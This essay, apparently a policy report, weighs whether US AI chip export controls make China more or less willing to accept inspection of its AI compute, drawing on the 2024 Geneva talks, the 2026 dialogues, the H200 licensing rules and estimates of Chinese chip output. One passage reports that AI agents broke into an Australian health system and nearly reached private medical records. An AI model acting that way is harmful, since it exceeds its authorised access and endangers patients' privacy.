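American arms-control officials usually ask to inspect a site because they don't trust its owner. On Xiao's account, Chinese officials would instead want good relations before letting a rival in. Each new chip restriction then makes inspection less acceptable, even to a government that has nothing to hide.

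Inspection does not always require trust. The Soviet Union admitted American inspectors to its missile bases under a 1987 treaty, when the two countries were still adversaries. A claim about a country's diplomatic culture is also hard to test, because a government that refused inspection only to protect its secrets could give the same explanation.

In the March article, Xiao calls strategic trust in AI unrealistic for now, but argues that the technology spreads too quickly and behaves too unpredictably for governments to put off all cooperation until they trust each other. Xiao recommends exchanges about accidents, basic safety principles for high-risk uses, technical discussion of misuse, and ways to communicate in a crisis, none of which would require either country to open its data centres to outsiders.

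The second article, *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026), appeared on 3 September, shortly before the AI dialogue began. It describes a cycle of retaliation. Americans accused Chinese developers of copying American models, Bessent floated sanctions on Chinese AI companies, and China's commerce ministry accused Washington of hegemonism. China's national vulnerability database then reported what it called a backdoor in Anthropic's Claude, and Alibaba banned its staff from using the model.

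Xiao wants officials to begin with misuse by terrorists and criminals, where the two countries' interests are closest, and with failures of advanced models. For failures, Xiao proposes a joint technical group to discuss testing, incident reports and responsible release. Xiao also proposes emergency contacts in the relevant agencies, which could develop into a permanent crisis channel. Xiao writes that progress will depend on a minimum of mutual confidence, and that avoiding new sanctions or technology restrictions "immediately preceding a dialogue" would help.

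This request is modest, since Xiao doesn't ask the United States to remove its existing controls. Xiao also criticises Beijing for failing to publish a clear agenda. Neither article mentions inspection or compute monitoring. To conclude from Xiao's argument that China would refuse inspectors, one has to infer that data centres are among the sensitive fields in which trust must come first, which is plausible but not something Xiao says.

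### Money for Chinese chips

A Chinese company that cannot buy from Nvidia may spend the money at Huawei instead. Denial therefore brings customers to Chinese chipmakers and gives officials a reason to subsidise them. Triolo cites Huawei's effort to rebuild the semiconductor supply chain inside China as evidence that Chinese companies are hard to hold back. Wessner (2026), in *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition*, concludes that the controls can delay China but cannot secure a lasting American lead.

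Chinese security officials make a similar case for domestic technology. In September 2026 Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published an essay on six kinds of AI risk. He began with political security and warned that a forged video of a senior leader could cause unrest. His remedies, as Lee summarises them, were stronger Party leadership, tighter governance of data and online information, better monitoring of risks, and more technological capacity at home, none of which requires a foreign partner.

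Self-reliance shrinks the share of China's chips to which a foreign seller can attach conditions such as inspection. It also gives a protected industry an interest in keeping foreign competitors out. If the Chinese government agreed to admit inspectors in return for American chips, Chinese chipmakers would lose sales and have inspectors in their factories. Beijing's limits on H200 imports suggest that this interest already has some influence on policy.

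But China was subsidising its chip industry long before the October 2022 export controls, so denial can explain only part of its push for self-reliance. And self-reliance makes China less willing to accept inspection in exchange for chips specifically. Even if China built all its own processors, it could still accept inspectors in return for limits on American AI.

### A reason to hide

If China agreed to declare every AI chip on its territory, an honest declaration would list smuggled American chips by serial number. American investigators could match those numbers with Nvidia's sales records, find the distributor that passed the chips on, and close the route. China would then lose part of its chip supply because it had declared honestly.

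The same goes for inspections of chip factories. Inspectors who followed silicon through a Chinese plant would see which foreign machines the plant relied on and perhaps which spare parts it was short of. That would be very useful to American officials drafting the next equipment controls. Without chip denial, a rival's intelligence services would still be interested in such facts, but nobody would use them to write export rules.

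Chow (2026) reports in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* that former US officials recommended the dialogue because it would give Washington insight into Beijing's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. They were defending engagement to an American audience, but a Chinese security official could cite the same remark as a reason not to let anyone inspect a data centre.

This seems the most persuasive part of the resistance view, because it doesn't depend on resentment or on a theory of Chinese diplomacy. Even if the Chinese government fully trusted American motives, it would lose smuggled chips by declaring them. The incentive to hide is strong under a national registry or factory inspection, and weaker under workload monitoring in a data centre full of legally imported H200s. Washington could reduce that incentive by promising not to use declarations for enforcement,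 or by offering an amnesty for chips already in China, but Beijing would have to believe that the promise would last.

Chinese officials and scholars appear to have published very little, in Chinese or English, about compute verification. In his July speech, Xi urged countries to set up technological monitoring and early-warning systems, which each government would presumably run at home. Most of the Chinese evidence for the view that denial makes China refuse inspection therefore concerns American motives and bears only indirectly on whether China would open its data centres.

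### Geneva, May 2024

People on every side of this debate cite the first official AI talks between the United States and China. Joe Biden and Xi had agreed at Woodside, California, in November 2023 that their governments' experts should discuss the risks of advanced AI. The talks took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024, nineteen months after the first chip rule.

American officials limited the agenda before the meeting. One told reporters that policies to protect American technology were not negotiable, and that the United States would raise its worries about China's military and security uses of AI (South China Morning Post, 2024). An American official also said the meeting would not promote technical collaboration or joint research. Global Times quoted that remark the day after the meeting as proof that Washington had never wanted real progress.

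Each government published an account afterwards. *Statement by NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (2024) called the discussion candid and constructive and said that the United States had raised concerns about the misuse of AI, "including by the PRC". PBS noted that Watson did not specify the misuse. China described the exchange as in-depth and professional, called for the United Nations to lead on AI governance, and said that it had made clear its "solemn position" on American "restrictions and repression", in the wording of CGTN's *China, U.S. hold first meeting of inter-governmental dialogue on AI* (2024). Geopolitechs, a newsletter that translated the Chinese original, saw very limited consensus and no material result. The two governments did not hold another official AI dialogue for more than two years.

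McGuire argues that China treated a safety meeting as a chance to complain about chip controls. In a Brookings Institution commentary, *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) instead blame a mismatch between the delegations. The United States sent technical experts and China sent political and foreign-policy officials, so the conversation turned to politics and trade. Better-matched delegations could prevent a repeat if MacCarthy and Schonander are right, but not if McGuire is.

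The official lists of delegates complicate both explanations. A diplomat led the Chinese delegation, but it also included the science and industry ministries, the state planning commission and the internet regulator. The American delegation included the Commerce Department, which writes the chip controls, even though the controls were not negotiable at the meeting. The lists name agencies but only a few people, so they don't show how much technical knowledge either side had. Only one sentence of the Chinese account concerns the restrictions, but McGuire served in the White House that sent the American delegation, so he may know that they took up more of the meeting.

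Chinese commentators gave a simpler explanation. Global Times' *US needs to abandon hypocrisy in AI cooperation with China* (2024) called it "an unrealistic fantasy" to suppress China and expect it to follow the American lead in a dialogue. A commentary from RSIS (2024), a Singaporean research institute, took a similar but milder view, judging that nobody could fully separate talks on AI from the wider relationship. It expected export controls to remain a source of friction.

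What happened in Geneva fits either account, because a government would have complained about the controls whether it sincerely thought they made cooperation impossible or saw a chance to get them relaxed. Once it was clear that the controls were staying, a government with a sincere objection would refuse to go further, but one that had only been bargaining might drop the subject and sign whatever else suited it.

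### What China agreed to in 2026

China faced roughly that choice in September 2026. On the 20th, Bessent and Greer met Vice-Premier He Lifeng in Manhattan and proposed that the two countries notify each other of serious AI incidents. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that chip controls stayed off the agenda, although they were the subject Beijing had most consistently wanted to reopen. The first Chinese account of the talks did not mention the American proposal. Within a week, however, Xi had agreed to an incident channel and a continuing dialogue while the chip controls remained in force.

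Two months later, on 16 November, the United States did what Xiao had asked it to avoid and announced the remote-access rule. The leaders were to meet three days later, and the next AI session was due that month. The foreign ministry said that the rule ran counter to "the common understandings between the two countries", according to *China-US tech tensions flare ahead of Trump-Xi talks*, but the commerce ministry still urged Washington to settle the matter through consultation. *Xi pitches AI cooperation before the Shenzhen summit with Trump* (Stan, 2026) reports that Xi was making a public case for AI cooperation by 18 November. He and Trump reached their understanding on military decisions the next day. The damage may take longer to appear. Analysts in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) listed the new curbs among the things that could strain the détente.

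These events count against the broader claims made by critics of denial. Triolo wrote in 2025 that American policy had blocked progress towards an international safety regime and would continue to do so. Global Times suggested in 2024 that China would not cooperate while the United States was suppressing it. China did cooperate later that year, when Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, and it has since cooperated a little under tighter controls.

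They are much weaker evidence against the claim about inspection. China can choose what to disclose in a dialogue or through an incident channel, so it could accept both without revealing any smuggled chips or letting anyone into a Huawei plant. Both are also close to what Xiao had recommended for countries that do not trust each other. Someone who accepted all of Xiao's March article would have expected China to agree to the channel in September and still refuse inspectors.

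The distinction also weakens the resistance view, since its supporters can't dismiss the 2026 agreements as mere talk and then treat the complaints at Geneva as evidence about inspection. They would have to show that China was more open to inspection before the chip controls, or would be without them. The wariness of arms control that McGuire describes among Chinese strategists grew out of nuclear weapons and the Soviet collapse, so the chip controls cannot have created all of China's reluctance. If Washington lifted the controls, a Chinese declaration would no longer endanger the country's chip supply, but foreign inspectors would still learn a great deal about its AI industry.

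## The case that other things decide, and the questions on which the views part

Part of China's reluctance to admit inspectors is older than the chip controls and would probably outlast them. If that part is large, tightening or loosening the controls won't much change China's willingness to accept verification. On the separate-tracks view, whether China accepts checks on its AI depends on other factors, and officials should keep chip denial out of talks about AI risk. People who hold this view can still disagree about denial itself. McGuire wants the controls as tight as possible, and he also wants them kept out of those talks.

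### Talks without a trade

MacCarthy and Schonander want the US-China dialogue to be a regular exchange between the two governments' technical experts on a short list of dangers, such as cyberattacks, help with biological or nuclear weapons, and failures that could damage critical infrastructure. Each side would describe how it tests a model for these dangers before release and what it does about them. MacCarthy and Schonander reject any "transactional quid pro quo", such as better chips for China in exchange for limits on its open-source models, and would leave any discussion of export controls to other talks.

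The separation would also restrain the United States. MacCarthy and Schonander write that it should not use safety talks to hold back Chinese AI, since that is the purpose of export controls. They expect Beijing to see any pressure to give up open-source models as an indirect way to hold back Chinese AI. This restraint partly answers the Chinese complaint that safety is another name for containment.

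Their model is the 2024 statement in which Biden and Xi affirmed human control over the use of nuclear weapons. By their account, neither leader's policy depended on the other's, and diplomats negotiated only the timing and setting of the announcement. Such a statement needs no inspection, since a government that keeps humans in charge of its nuclear weapons because it thinks this wise would continue to do so even if it caught the other side cheating.

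Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, bases an approach he calls "AI safety in parallel" on steps of this kind (*A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, 2026). Under this approach, each government makes its own AI safer because its own security requires it, "regardless of what the other does". For example, a Chinese developer that tests whether a model can design a new pathogen makes China safer even if no American developer runs the same test.

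The two countries would still talk, partly to share methods. Sheehan would share a technique even with an adversary if it made a model 25 percent safer and 2 percent more capable. Talks would also let each side judge how seriously the other takes a danger. American officials could not simply believe a Chinese assurance, but after a few meetings they could usually tell whether their counterparts had thought the problem through. Sheehan doesn't want China to use the talks to trade safety measures for looser chip controls, and he writes that "we should walk away" if that is all Chinese officials want.

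Neither proposal includes compute verification, because steps that a government would take anyway don't need it. Verification matters when each side will act only if the other does, as with slowing down, since a country that slows down alone falls behind. Sheehan accepts that parallel steps may not be enough and treats binding agreements as a bonus. MacCarthy and Schonander think red lines might come after the two sides have rebuilt some trust. All three advise on how to run a dialogue now and leave open what would make China accept inspectors later.

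The 2026 commitments fit this approach. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, classes the dialogue and the incident channel as confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps rivals take to become more transparent to each other. She does not count them as arms control because they include no enforcement or verification.

Work on verification methods could begin on the safety track even if no one has decided to use them. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) assesses the risks of cooperating in four areas of research, and concludes that developing verification mechanisms may be well suited to cooperation between rivals. Chinese engineers who had helped design a monitoring device would at least know what it could and couldn't reveal.

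### Whether the tracks can stay apart

The United States cannot keep chip controls and AI safety talks separate by itself. *MAD problem* (2026), an article in The Economist, cites people familiar with the 2024 Geneva talks who say that Chinese officials refused to discuss AI safety until the United States lifted its chip controls. That is a stronger claim than the complaint in China's published account. American diplomats also told the magazine that China broke off climate talks in 2022 because Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, had visited Taiwan, which is even less related to climate policy than chips are to AI safety.

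In September 2026, however, China accepted an AI dialogue with chips off the agenda. Beijing may have come to see AI as dangerous enough to discuss separately. But the United States was also licensing H200 exports to China by then, so Chinese officials had less to protest about than in 2024 and may still have linked the two subjects.

The Cold War offers better evidence that denial and inspection can coexist. *The Strategic Logic of the AI Arms Race* (2026) describes a nuclear order that combined verified US-Soviet treaties with export controls, most notably on missile technology. For most of the Cold War, the United States and its allies also ran a joint embargo, known as CoCom, on sales of advanced technology, including computers, to the Soviet bloc. The embargo was still in force in 1987 when Moscow agreed to admit American inspectors to its missile bases.

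But the inspectors were counting Soviet missiles, while the embargo covered Western computers and machine tools, so showing an inspector a missile did not help the United States enforce the embargo. Inspectors verifying AI compute would be counting the chips that the United States is trying to withhold. This makes compute verification harder to keep separate from export controls than almost any other kind of arms control.

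### Waiting for a fright

Some people doubt that the agenda matters much until both governments have had a bad scare. They usually cite the Cuban missile crisis. Lawfare recounts that Soviet diplomats in Washington still sent messages by telegraph runner in 1962, and that the crisis persuaded both countries that ordinary diplomacy was too slow for nuclear weapons. In 1963 they agreed to set up a hotline. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, told The Economist that "you only see real momentum after a tragic accident", and pointed to the global standards that followed the 1984 Bhopal chemical disaster and the 1986 Chernobyl meltdown.

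Smaller scares have already had some effect. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its Claude Mythos model had found previously unknown flaws in widely used software. MacCarthy and Schonander call this the turning point for efforts to restart the official talks, and Trump and Xi agreed to a dialogue the next month. In September the Australian government disclosed that OpenAI's AI agents had broken into its health system in June and nearly reached private medical records. OpenAI did not discover the breach until August, according to Kennedy's *How 2026 AI race compares to 1962 Cuban Missile Crisis* (2026). Zilan Qian, who objects to calling export controls safety work, asked Kennedy what would happen if an American agent next hacked a Chinese website. In that case, Beijing would need a way to learn that nobody had ordered the attack.

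An incident channel is a sensible answer to that problem, and like the 1963 hotline it requires no inspection. The missile crisis that led to the hotline also led to a treaty in August 1963 that banned nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water. The treaty left out underground tests because the Soviet Union offered only two or three inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. So even a brush with nuclear war that badly frightened both leaders did not get them to agree on inspections, and the Soviet Union took another quarter of a century to admit inspectors to its missile bases.

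An AI disaster might do more to bring about verification than the Cuban missile crisis did. That crisis mainly exposed slow communication, but if investigators traced an AI disaster to a training run that nobody outside one country had known about, checks on compute would be the natural remedy. This is speculation, and it depends on the kind of accident.

The Soviet case also suggests that the balance of power affects how governments respond to a fright. The historian Niall Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, writes that the superpowers did not limit their arsenals until the 1970s because Moscow would not discuss it before it had caught up. He argues that China should negotiate now because it is behind and therefore exposed to an American first move. But the Soviet Union, his own example, was also behind, and it waited. Tong Zhao, an expert on nuclear arms control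 at Carnegie, told The Economist that Chinese strategists are generally sceptical of agreements with a technologically superior power. The "unequal treaties" that foreign powers imposed on China in the 19th century have left officials wary of terms that might fix their country in second place. If Zhao is right, denying China chips delays the point at which even a frightened China feels strong enough to sign.

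### Washington's own refusal

China's willingness matters only if the United States would also accept an agreement, and the White House has spent the year ruling out the kind of institution that might run one. In February 2026 Michael Kratsios, its science adviser, told a summit in New Delhi, "We totally reject global governance of AI", according to New India Abroad's *US rejects global AI governance, pushes sovereign stack at Delhi summit* (2026). In *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (2026), he also complained that forums such as the UN's dialogue on AI governance maintain "a general atmosphere of fear". In September he applied the same view to the new dialogue with China, and Stan adds that the United States has asked the G20 not to govern AI either.

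Trump took the same position in Shenzhen on 19 November, telling Asia-Pacific leaders that he would oppose "globalist" efforts to regulate or stifle AI (Castillo and Kurtenbach, 2026, *APEC serves as a backdrop for big power politics*). EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that he called for cooperation on the technology in his meeting with Xi, according to the Chinese foreign ministry, but that the ministry's account describes no specific safety mechanism.

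A president could reject a global regulator and still sign a treaty with China alone. The Economist reports that officials in Washington favour a bilateral approach, since America and China hold about 90 percent of the world's frontier computing power. It also says a formal agreement to share safety-test results would probably need inspections, or reports on data-centre activity to an international umpire. American officials have given no sign that they would accept either at home.

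If the United States would refuse reciprocal checks on any terms, there would be no treaty however willing China was to accept inspection. But a later administration might accept them, and an agreement to sell chips to Chinese data centres that admit inspectors would not require inspection in America. The effect of denial on China's willingness therefore still matters, but the absence of an agreement in 2026 is poor evidence of what that effect is.

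### What China would have to weigh

The three views are easier to compare if one writes down the things China would weigh. What follows is an illustration and not a published model. Suppose China accepts a given kind of inspection if

**pA + R > E + S**

Here *A* is the value to China of the access to chips, chipmaking tools or rented compute it would get in return. *p* is the chance, as China sees it, that the United States would grant this access and not withdraw it. *R* is the value to China of matching American restraint, minus what China would lose by limiting its own AI. *E* (exposure) is the harm China expects from what inspectors would learn. *S* is the political damage from being seen to yield.

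The left side is what the offer is worth to China, and the right side is the least it must be worth. For simplicity, the probability applies only to access. An American promise of restraint could also fail, so *R* should already allow for China's doubts about it.

| Term | Leverage view | Resistance view | Separate-tracks view |
|---|---|---|---|
| *A*, access | Denial raises it from zero, because the United States can sell back what it withholds | Denial lowers it over time by helping Chinese chips replace imports | Negotiators should leave it at zero |
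| *p*, chance that access lasts | Delivery in stages can keep it high | Each new restriction lowers it | Irrelevant if nobody offers access |
| *R*, American restraint | Denial raises it, because a China further behind has more to fear | Denial may lower it, if the limits would keep China in second place | Depends on how dangerous AI looks and whether Washington offers limits |
| *E*, exposure | Little change | Denial raises it, because a declaration could cost China its smuggled supply | Depends mainly on the method of inspection |
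| *S*, cost of yielding | Little change | Denial raises it, because accepting looks like surrender | Stays low if talks never mention chips |

The two kinds of leverage appear in different rows. Selling access back works through *A*, and negotiating from a lead works through *R*. Supporters of the resistance view make a claim about every row, but they don't need every claim to be true. A large enough rise in exposure alone would make China refuse, even if it trusted the United States to deliver the chips and didn't care about appearances.

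### Four cases

The numbers below are invented, and only their sizes relative to one another matter.

| Case | *A* | *p* | *R* | *E* | *S* | Offer, *pA + R* | Price, *E + S* | China's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early denial | 10 | 0.8 | 2 | 5 | 2 | 10 | 7 | Accepts |
| Late denial | 6 | 0.5 | 2 | 7 | 3 | 5 | 10 | Refuses |
| No denial, little restraint | 0 | n/a | 2 | 3 | 0.5 | 2 | 3.5 | Refuses |
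| No denial, more restraint | 0 | n/a | 4 | 3 | 0.5 | 4 | 3.5 | Accepts |

In the early case, the United States has recently cut off chips that Chinese developers badly need, and Beijing thinks an offer to restore them would probably hold. China accepts because the offer is worth 10 to it and the drawbacks come to 7. Some years later, Chinese factories make tolerable substitutes, so access is worth only 6. Washington has also changed its rules so often that Beijing sees about an even chance of it keeping its promise. The same kind of offer is now worth 5. The drawbacks have risen to 10 because China has more to hide and the dispute is more public, so China refuses.

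If the United States doesn't deny China advanced chips, it can't offer access to them in exchange for verification, so China's decision depends on how much it values American restraint. China refuses verification if that value is 2 and accepts if it is 4.

With the same American restraint, early denial doubles the return China requires to accept inspection, from 3.5 without denial to 7. If "more willing" means accepting inspection for a smaller return, denial makes China less willing. But China now accepts inspection when it would otherwise have refused, because the United States can offer something worth 8 to China after allowing for doubt. An advocate of leverage could therefore be right about the deal while a critic of denial is right about China's attitude.

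The early bargain can fail if a single number changes. If only the value of access falls to 6, the offer is worth 6.8, just short of the 7 it must exceed, and China refuses. If only China's trust in the promise falls to 0.5, the offer is worth exactly 7, which is still not enough. A rise in exposure to 7 would not by itself prevent the deal, though different starting numbers could easily reverse that. By the late stage, even certainty of getting the chips would not by itself secure a deal, because the offer would be worth 8 and would need to exceed 10.

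If a government wants to negotiate from a lead and never sell the chips, *A* is zero. American restraint would then have to be worth more than 10 to China in the late-denial case, compared with 3.5 if there had been no denial. Pressure therefore has to increase the value of American restraint to China faster than it increases the burden of inspection. McGuire gives reasons to expect the first effect but says little about the size of the second.

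A shared scare would also work mainly through *R*, and would also have less effect after years of denial. Where there had been no denial, a scare that raised *R*, the value of American restraint, from 2 to 4 would be enough. In the late case, *R* would have to rise above 7, even with chips included in the offer. So someone who thinks that only fear will change minds still has a reason to care about chip policy, unless that policy affects neither *E* nor *S*.

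The White House currently offers China neither chips in exchange for inspection nor limits on American AI. Both terms on the left are therefore close to zero, so China would refuse in every case.

Some of the terms that the illustration treats as separate move together. For instance, an amnesty for smuggled chips would raise *A* by giving China secure access to hardware, and lower *E* by removing a reason to conceal it. The harm from exposure also varies with the method of inspection, so under the same policy China might accept location checks on imported chips but refuse inspectors entry to a Huawei plant.

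### What the disagreement turns on

Most of these terms depend on facts that one can look for:

- Does China still want American chips? If Beijing turns away chips that it is free to buy, the United States has less to sell back than the leverage view supposes.
- What would inspectors learn, and who else would see it? A method that confirmed a count without revealing where the chips came from would lower the exposure cost even while denial continued.
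- Do governments under sanctions concede, and do they believe promises of relief? The answer bears on *p*, and on how much it costs a leader to give way in public.
- When other countries under sanctions admitted inspectors, did they gain by it? Chinese officials can study those cases too, and may judge American promises by them.
- What has China done when a foreign government made access conditional on an inspection or a pledge? If it agreed under pressure, the resistance view is too broad. If it refused similar checks from governments that were denying it nothing, then something other than denial explains at least part of the refusal.

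## Whether China still wants the chips it is denied

In 2025 and 2026, the United States offered to sell China AI chips that it had been withholding, and both times the Chinese government kept most of them out. The United States has never offered chips in return for inspection, so these offers are the closest thing to a test of what China would give for access.

### The H20 and the H200

Nvidia designed the H20 for China as a cut-down version of the H200 that met American export limits. The Trump administration stopped its export in April 2025 and allowed it again in July. From around August, the Chinese government itself blocked sales, according to Reuters' *China's customs agents told Nvidia's H200 chips are not permitted, sources say*. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the company's share of the Chinese AI chip market had fallen to zero. It had been about 95 percent before the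 United States tightened its controls.

On 8 December 2025 Trump announced that Chinese companies could buy the H200, which has more than six times the H20's processing power, with the US government taking 25 percent of the revenue. He had already declined to sell China a version of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chip, according to McGuire's *China's AI Chip Deficit*. Chinese companies soon ordered more than two million H200s at about $27,000 each, when Nvidia had 700,000 in stock.

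The Chinese government stepped in before the United States had published its terms. By 8 January, officials had reportedly told companies to pause their H200 orders (Nusca, 2026, *China reportedly tells tech firms to pause Nvidia H200 orders*). On 13 January they summoned companies to meetings and told them not to buy the chip unless necessary. The same week, customs authorities told agents that the H200 could not enter the country. One person briefed on the instructions told Reuters they were "basically a ban for now". Officials gave no reasons for the instructions.

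The American rule took effect on 15 January. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), officials no longer start from the presumption that they will refuse a licence for chips up to roughly the H200's level. They decide case by case, provided the exporter meets a list of conditions. The main ones are these:

- An American laboratory with no stake in the sale tests a sample from every shipment, on American soil, to confirm that the chips perform as the application says.
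- Exports of a chip to China may not exceed half of what customers in the United States have received, measured in processing power.
- The Chinese buyer has to screen its own customers, a practice known as *know your customer*, so that no military or blacklisted user can reach the chips over the internet. The exporter gives the US government a list of intended remote users from China and seven other places, including Russia and Iran.
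- The exporter describes the physical security at the buyer's site.
- A buyer that rents out compute may not pass the weights of models trained on the chips to users whom the licence does not name, unless the agency agrees.

The government collects the 25 percent payment separately from this rule, as an import tariff, because American law does not permit a fee on exports. TSMC makes the chips in Taiwan, and they enter the United States, where the laboratory tests them, before going on to China.

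Almost no H200s reached Chinese buyers for six months. Beijing agreed in January to admit several hundred thousand of the Nvidia chips, according to Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200*, and by early February it had given preliminary approval to ByteDance, Tencent, Alibaba and the AI developer DeepSeek. In March, American officials were discussing a cap of 75,000 chips per buyer, including similar chips from Nvidia's rival AMD, according to Bloomberg's *US Mulls Capping Nvidia H200 Sales at 75,000 per Chinese Buyer* (2026). The licences included the cap by 14 May. Reuters reported that day that Washington had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy the chips, but none had received any.

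In July the Chinese government was planning to let selected companies buy limited numbers of Nvidia's H200 chips if they could explain why a Chinese chip would not do (Feng 2026, *Game-changer?*). A few days later Jeffrey Kessler, an American export official, told Congress that shipments so far were "trivial" (Quaggin 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). By the middle of August, ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*, which draws on the Financial Times. It adds that Chinese regulators wanted companies to keep most of their allowance in Hong Kong, which does not have enough electricity to run the chips. The Financial Times put that allowance at up to 100,000 per company, while Reuters had reported 75,000.

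By early November about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong, according to another Reuters report, AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company had stopped shipping licensed chips of this generation to China. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that she gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent. Sales in the quarter to 25 October were $2.4 billion.

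At $27,000 a chip, $2.4 billion buys about 89,000 H200s, while 600,000 would cost about $16 billion. Most of the Hong Kong stock is therefore probably not in that quarter's sales. Some of it may still belong to Nvidia, which reportedly held about 500,000 H200s in August, most of them built for Chinese customers.

Under the US limit, ten buyers could have bought 75,000 chips each, or 750,000 in all. China's own limit was much tighter. Beijing's approvals could total fewer than 200,000, according to a July report by the technology publication The Information.

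### Why Beijing kept them out

The best-supported explanation is that the government wanted to protect Chinese chipmakers. US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told a Senate hearing in April that Beijing had not let companies buy because it wanted to keep their investment in its domestic industry, Reuters reported. Lutnick had an interest in blaming Beijing for the delay, but China's conduct fits his account. According to *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026), officials in some cases approved a purchase of foreign chips only if the buyer also bought Chinese ones, in a reported ratio of 70 Chinese to 30 foreign. And when the government relented in July, it wanted companies to prioritize Chinese processors for inference (running finished models) and keep the H200s for training.

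Chinese officials also feared that someone might tamper with the chips on their way through the United States, though people familiar with the arrangement described the detour mainly as a way around the ban on export fees. Around the same time, China's cabinet issued two regulations on supply chain security, and officials across the government began looking for foreign dependencies to remove, including an obvious one, Nvidia's chips.

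The licence conditions are a third possible reason, and the most relevant to verification. In February, Chinese customers were holding back orders until they knew the conditions, according to a Financial Times story summarised in Reuters' *Nvidia AI chip sales to China stalled by US security review*. One of Reuters' sources said in May that China had pulled back partly because of changes on the American side, but it was unclear which changes.

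The conditions were probably not the original cause. China blocked the H20 five months before the January rule, and it told companies to pause their H200 orders several days before the rule came out. Beijing could have anticipated strict terms for the H200, but it behaved in much the same way towards the H20, which came without them.

Nvidia objected to the conditions too. In early February the US government was ready to approve a sale to ByteDance, but Nvidia had not accepted the know-your-customer (KYC) requirement as drafted, according to a source in The Standard's *Nvidia's AI chip sale to ByteDance hinges on conditions*. Nvidia replied that "KYC is not the issue" and that any conditions had to be commercially practical. A week later Lutnick answered that Nvidia "must live with" the terms, Alper and Lawder report in *Nvidia must live with guardrails around its AI chip sales to China*.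 Nvidia stood to profit from the sale and had no Chinese state secrets to protect. If it still found the terms hard to accept, a Chinese buyer's hesitation over the same terms may have had little to do with hostility to American monitoring.

Beijing may also have been bargaining. McGuire wrote in December 2025 that its refusal of the H20 was "almost certainly a negotiating tactic", because any American chip would have helped Chinese companies that were short of compute. If so, the tactic worked, since Trump offered the much better H200 about four months after the refusal. China might likewise have turned down the H200 to try to get Blackwell.

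But China began admitting H200s in the summer although the United States had not publicly offered anything better, which would have weakened China's position if it was holding out for Blackwell. McGuire's forecast also depended on China accepting whatever chips it was allowed to buy. He warned against the sale because he calculated that exports of three million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could produce itself in any year before 2028 or 2029. Beijing then admitted a tiny fraction of that number.

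### Demand for chips and tolerance of monitoring

Some chips did reach the mainland under licence. Unless Washington quietly softened the final terms, ByteDance and Tencent agreed to screen their customers and to let Nvidia report remote users to the US government, and the Chinese government allowed them to. That is some evidence that Beijing will accept reports to a foreign government when it wants the chips badly enough.

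The reports are much less intrusive than inspection. The laboratory examines chips before they leave the United States, so it learns nothing about Chinese data centres. The agency may check an exporter's statements by "any methods it deems appropriate", which could conceivably include a visit, but the rule does not require buyers to admit anyone, and it does not require location verification or a record of what the chips compute.

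The condition on model weights goes further than the others because it gives an American agency a say in what a Chinese company may do with its own models. Alibaba rents out compute and also publishes the weights of many of its models. Read literally, the condition would bar it from publishing a model trained on licensed H200s without American permission. This might have been a serious obstacle, but accounts of the negotiations focus on know-your-customer terms, and it is hard to tell whether anyone in Beijing objected to the weights condition.

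The sales are a better guide to demand, at least for a chip that was no longer Nvidia's best. By the end of October, sellers on the mainland's unofficial market were asking more than 6 million yuan for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier. That is about $110,000 a card, roughly four times the official price, though a server also contains other expensive parts. Servers with Blackwell chips cost more than 20 million yuan. AsiaOne also cites an October Reuters report that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than three million of a weaker Nvidia graphics card that complies with the export rules, for a total of more than $35 billion.

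Chinese companies still want American chips, but their government would decide whether to admit inspectors. While companies compare the H200 with what Huawei can supply this year, the government also considers the sales Huawei would lose and the risk that Washington will later cut off supplies. It seems to have valued the first hundred thousand or so H200s for training, and to have regarded several hundred thousand more as useless or even harmful.

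In the inequality given earlier, *A* is how much the Chinese state values access to the chips, so companies' orders and prices on the unofficial market overstate it. An American negotiator who offered a million H200s in return for inspection would be offering far more chips than Beijing has been willing to take. Offering fewer, better chips might get something in return, but nobody has tested that because the United States has not offered Blackwell.

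### How many chips China can make

How long Beijing can keep refusing chips depends largely on Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips. Estimates of Huawei's output vary considerably.

McGuire collects several estimates of China's AI chip production for 2025. The US Commerce Department said in June of that year that China would make 200,000 AI chips, while people familiar with Huawei's plans expected 300,000 to 400,000. He also cites a forecast of 200,000 to 300,000 finished chips from SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies the chip industry. But The Decoder's *Huawei's AI chip production boom reportedly faces a critical shortage* puts SemiAnalysis's projection for the same year at 805,000. Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI, has since estimated 800,000.

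| Source of the estimate | Year | AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| US Commerce Department, for all of China | 2025 | 200,000 |
| SemiAnalysis, cited by McGuire | 2025 | 200,000–300,000 |
| People familiar with Huawei's plans | 2025 | 300,000–400,000 |
| SemiAnalysis, cited by The Decoder | 2025 | 805,000 |
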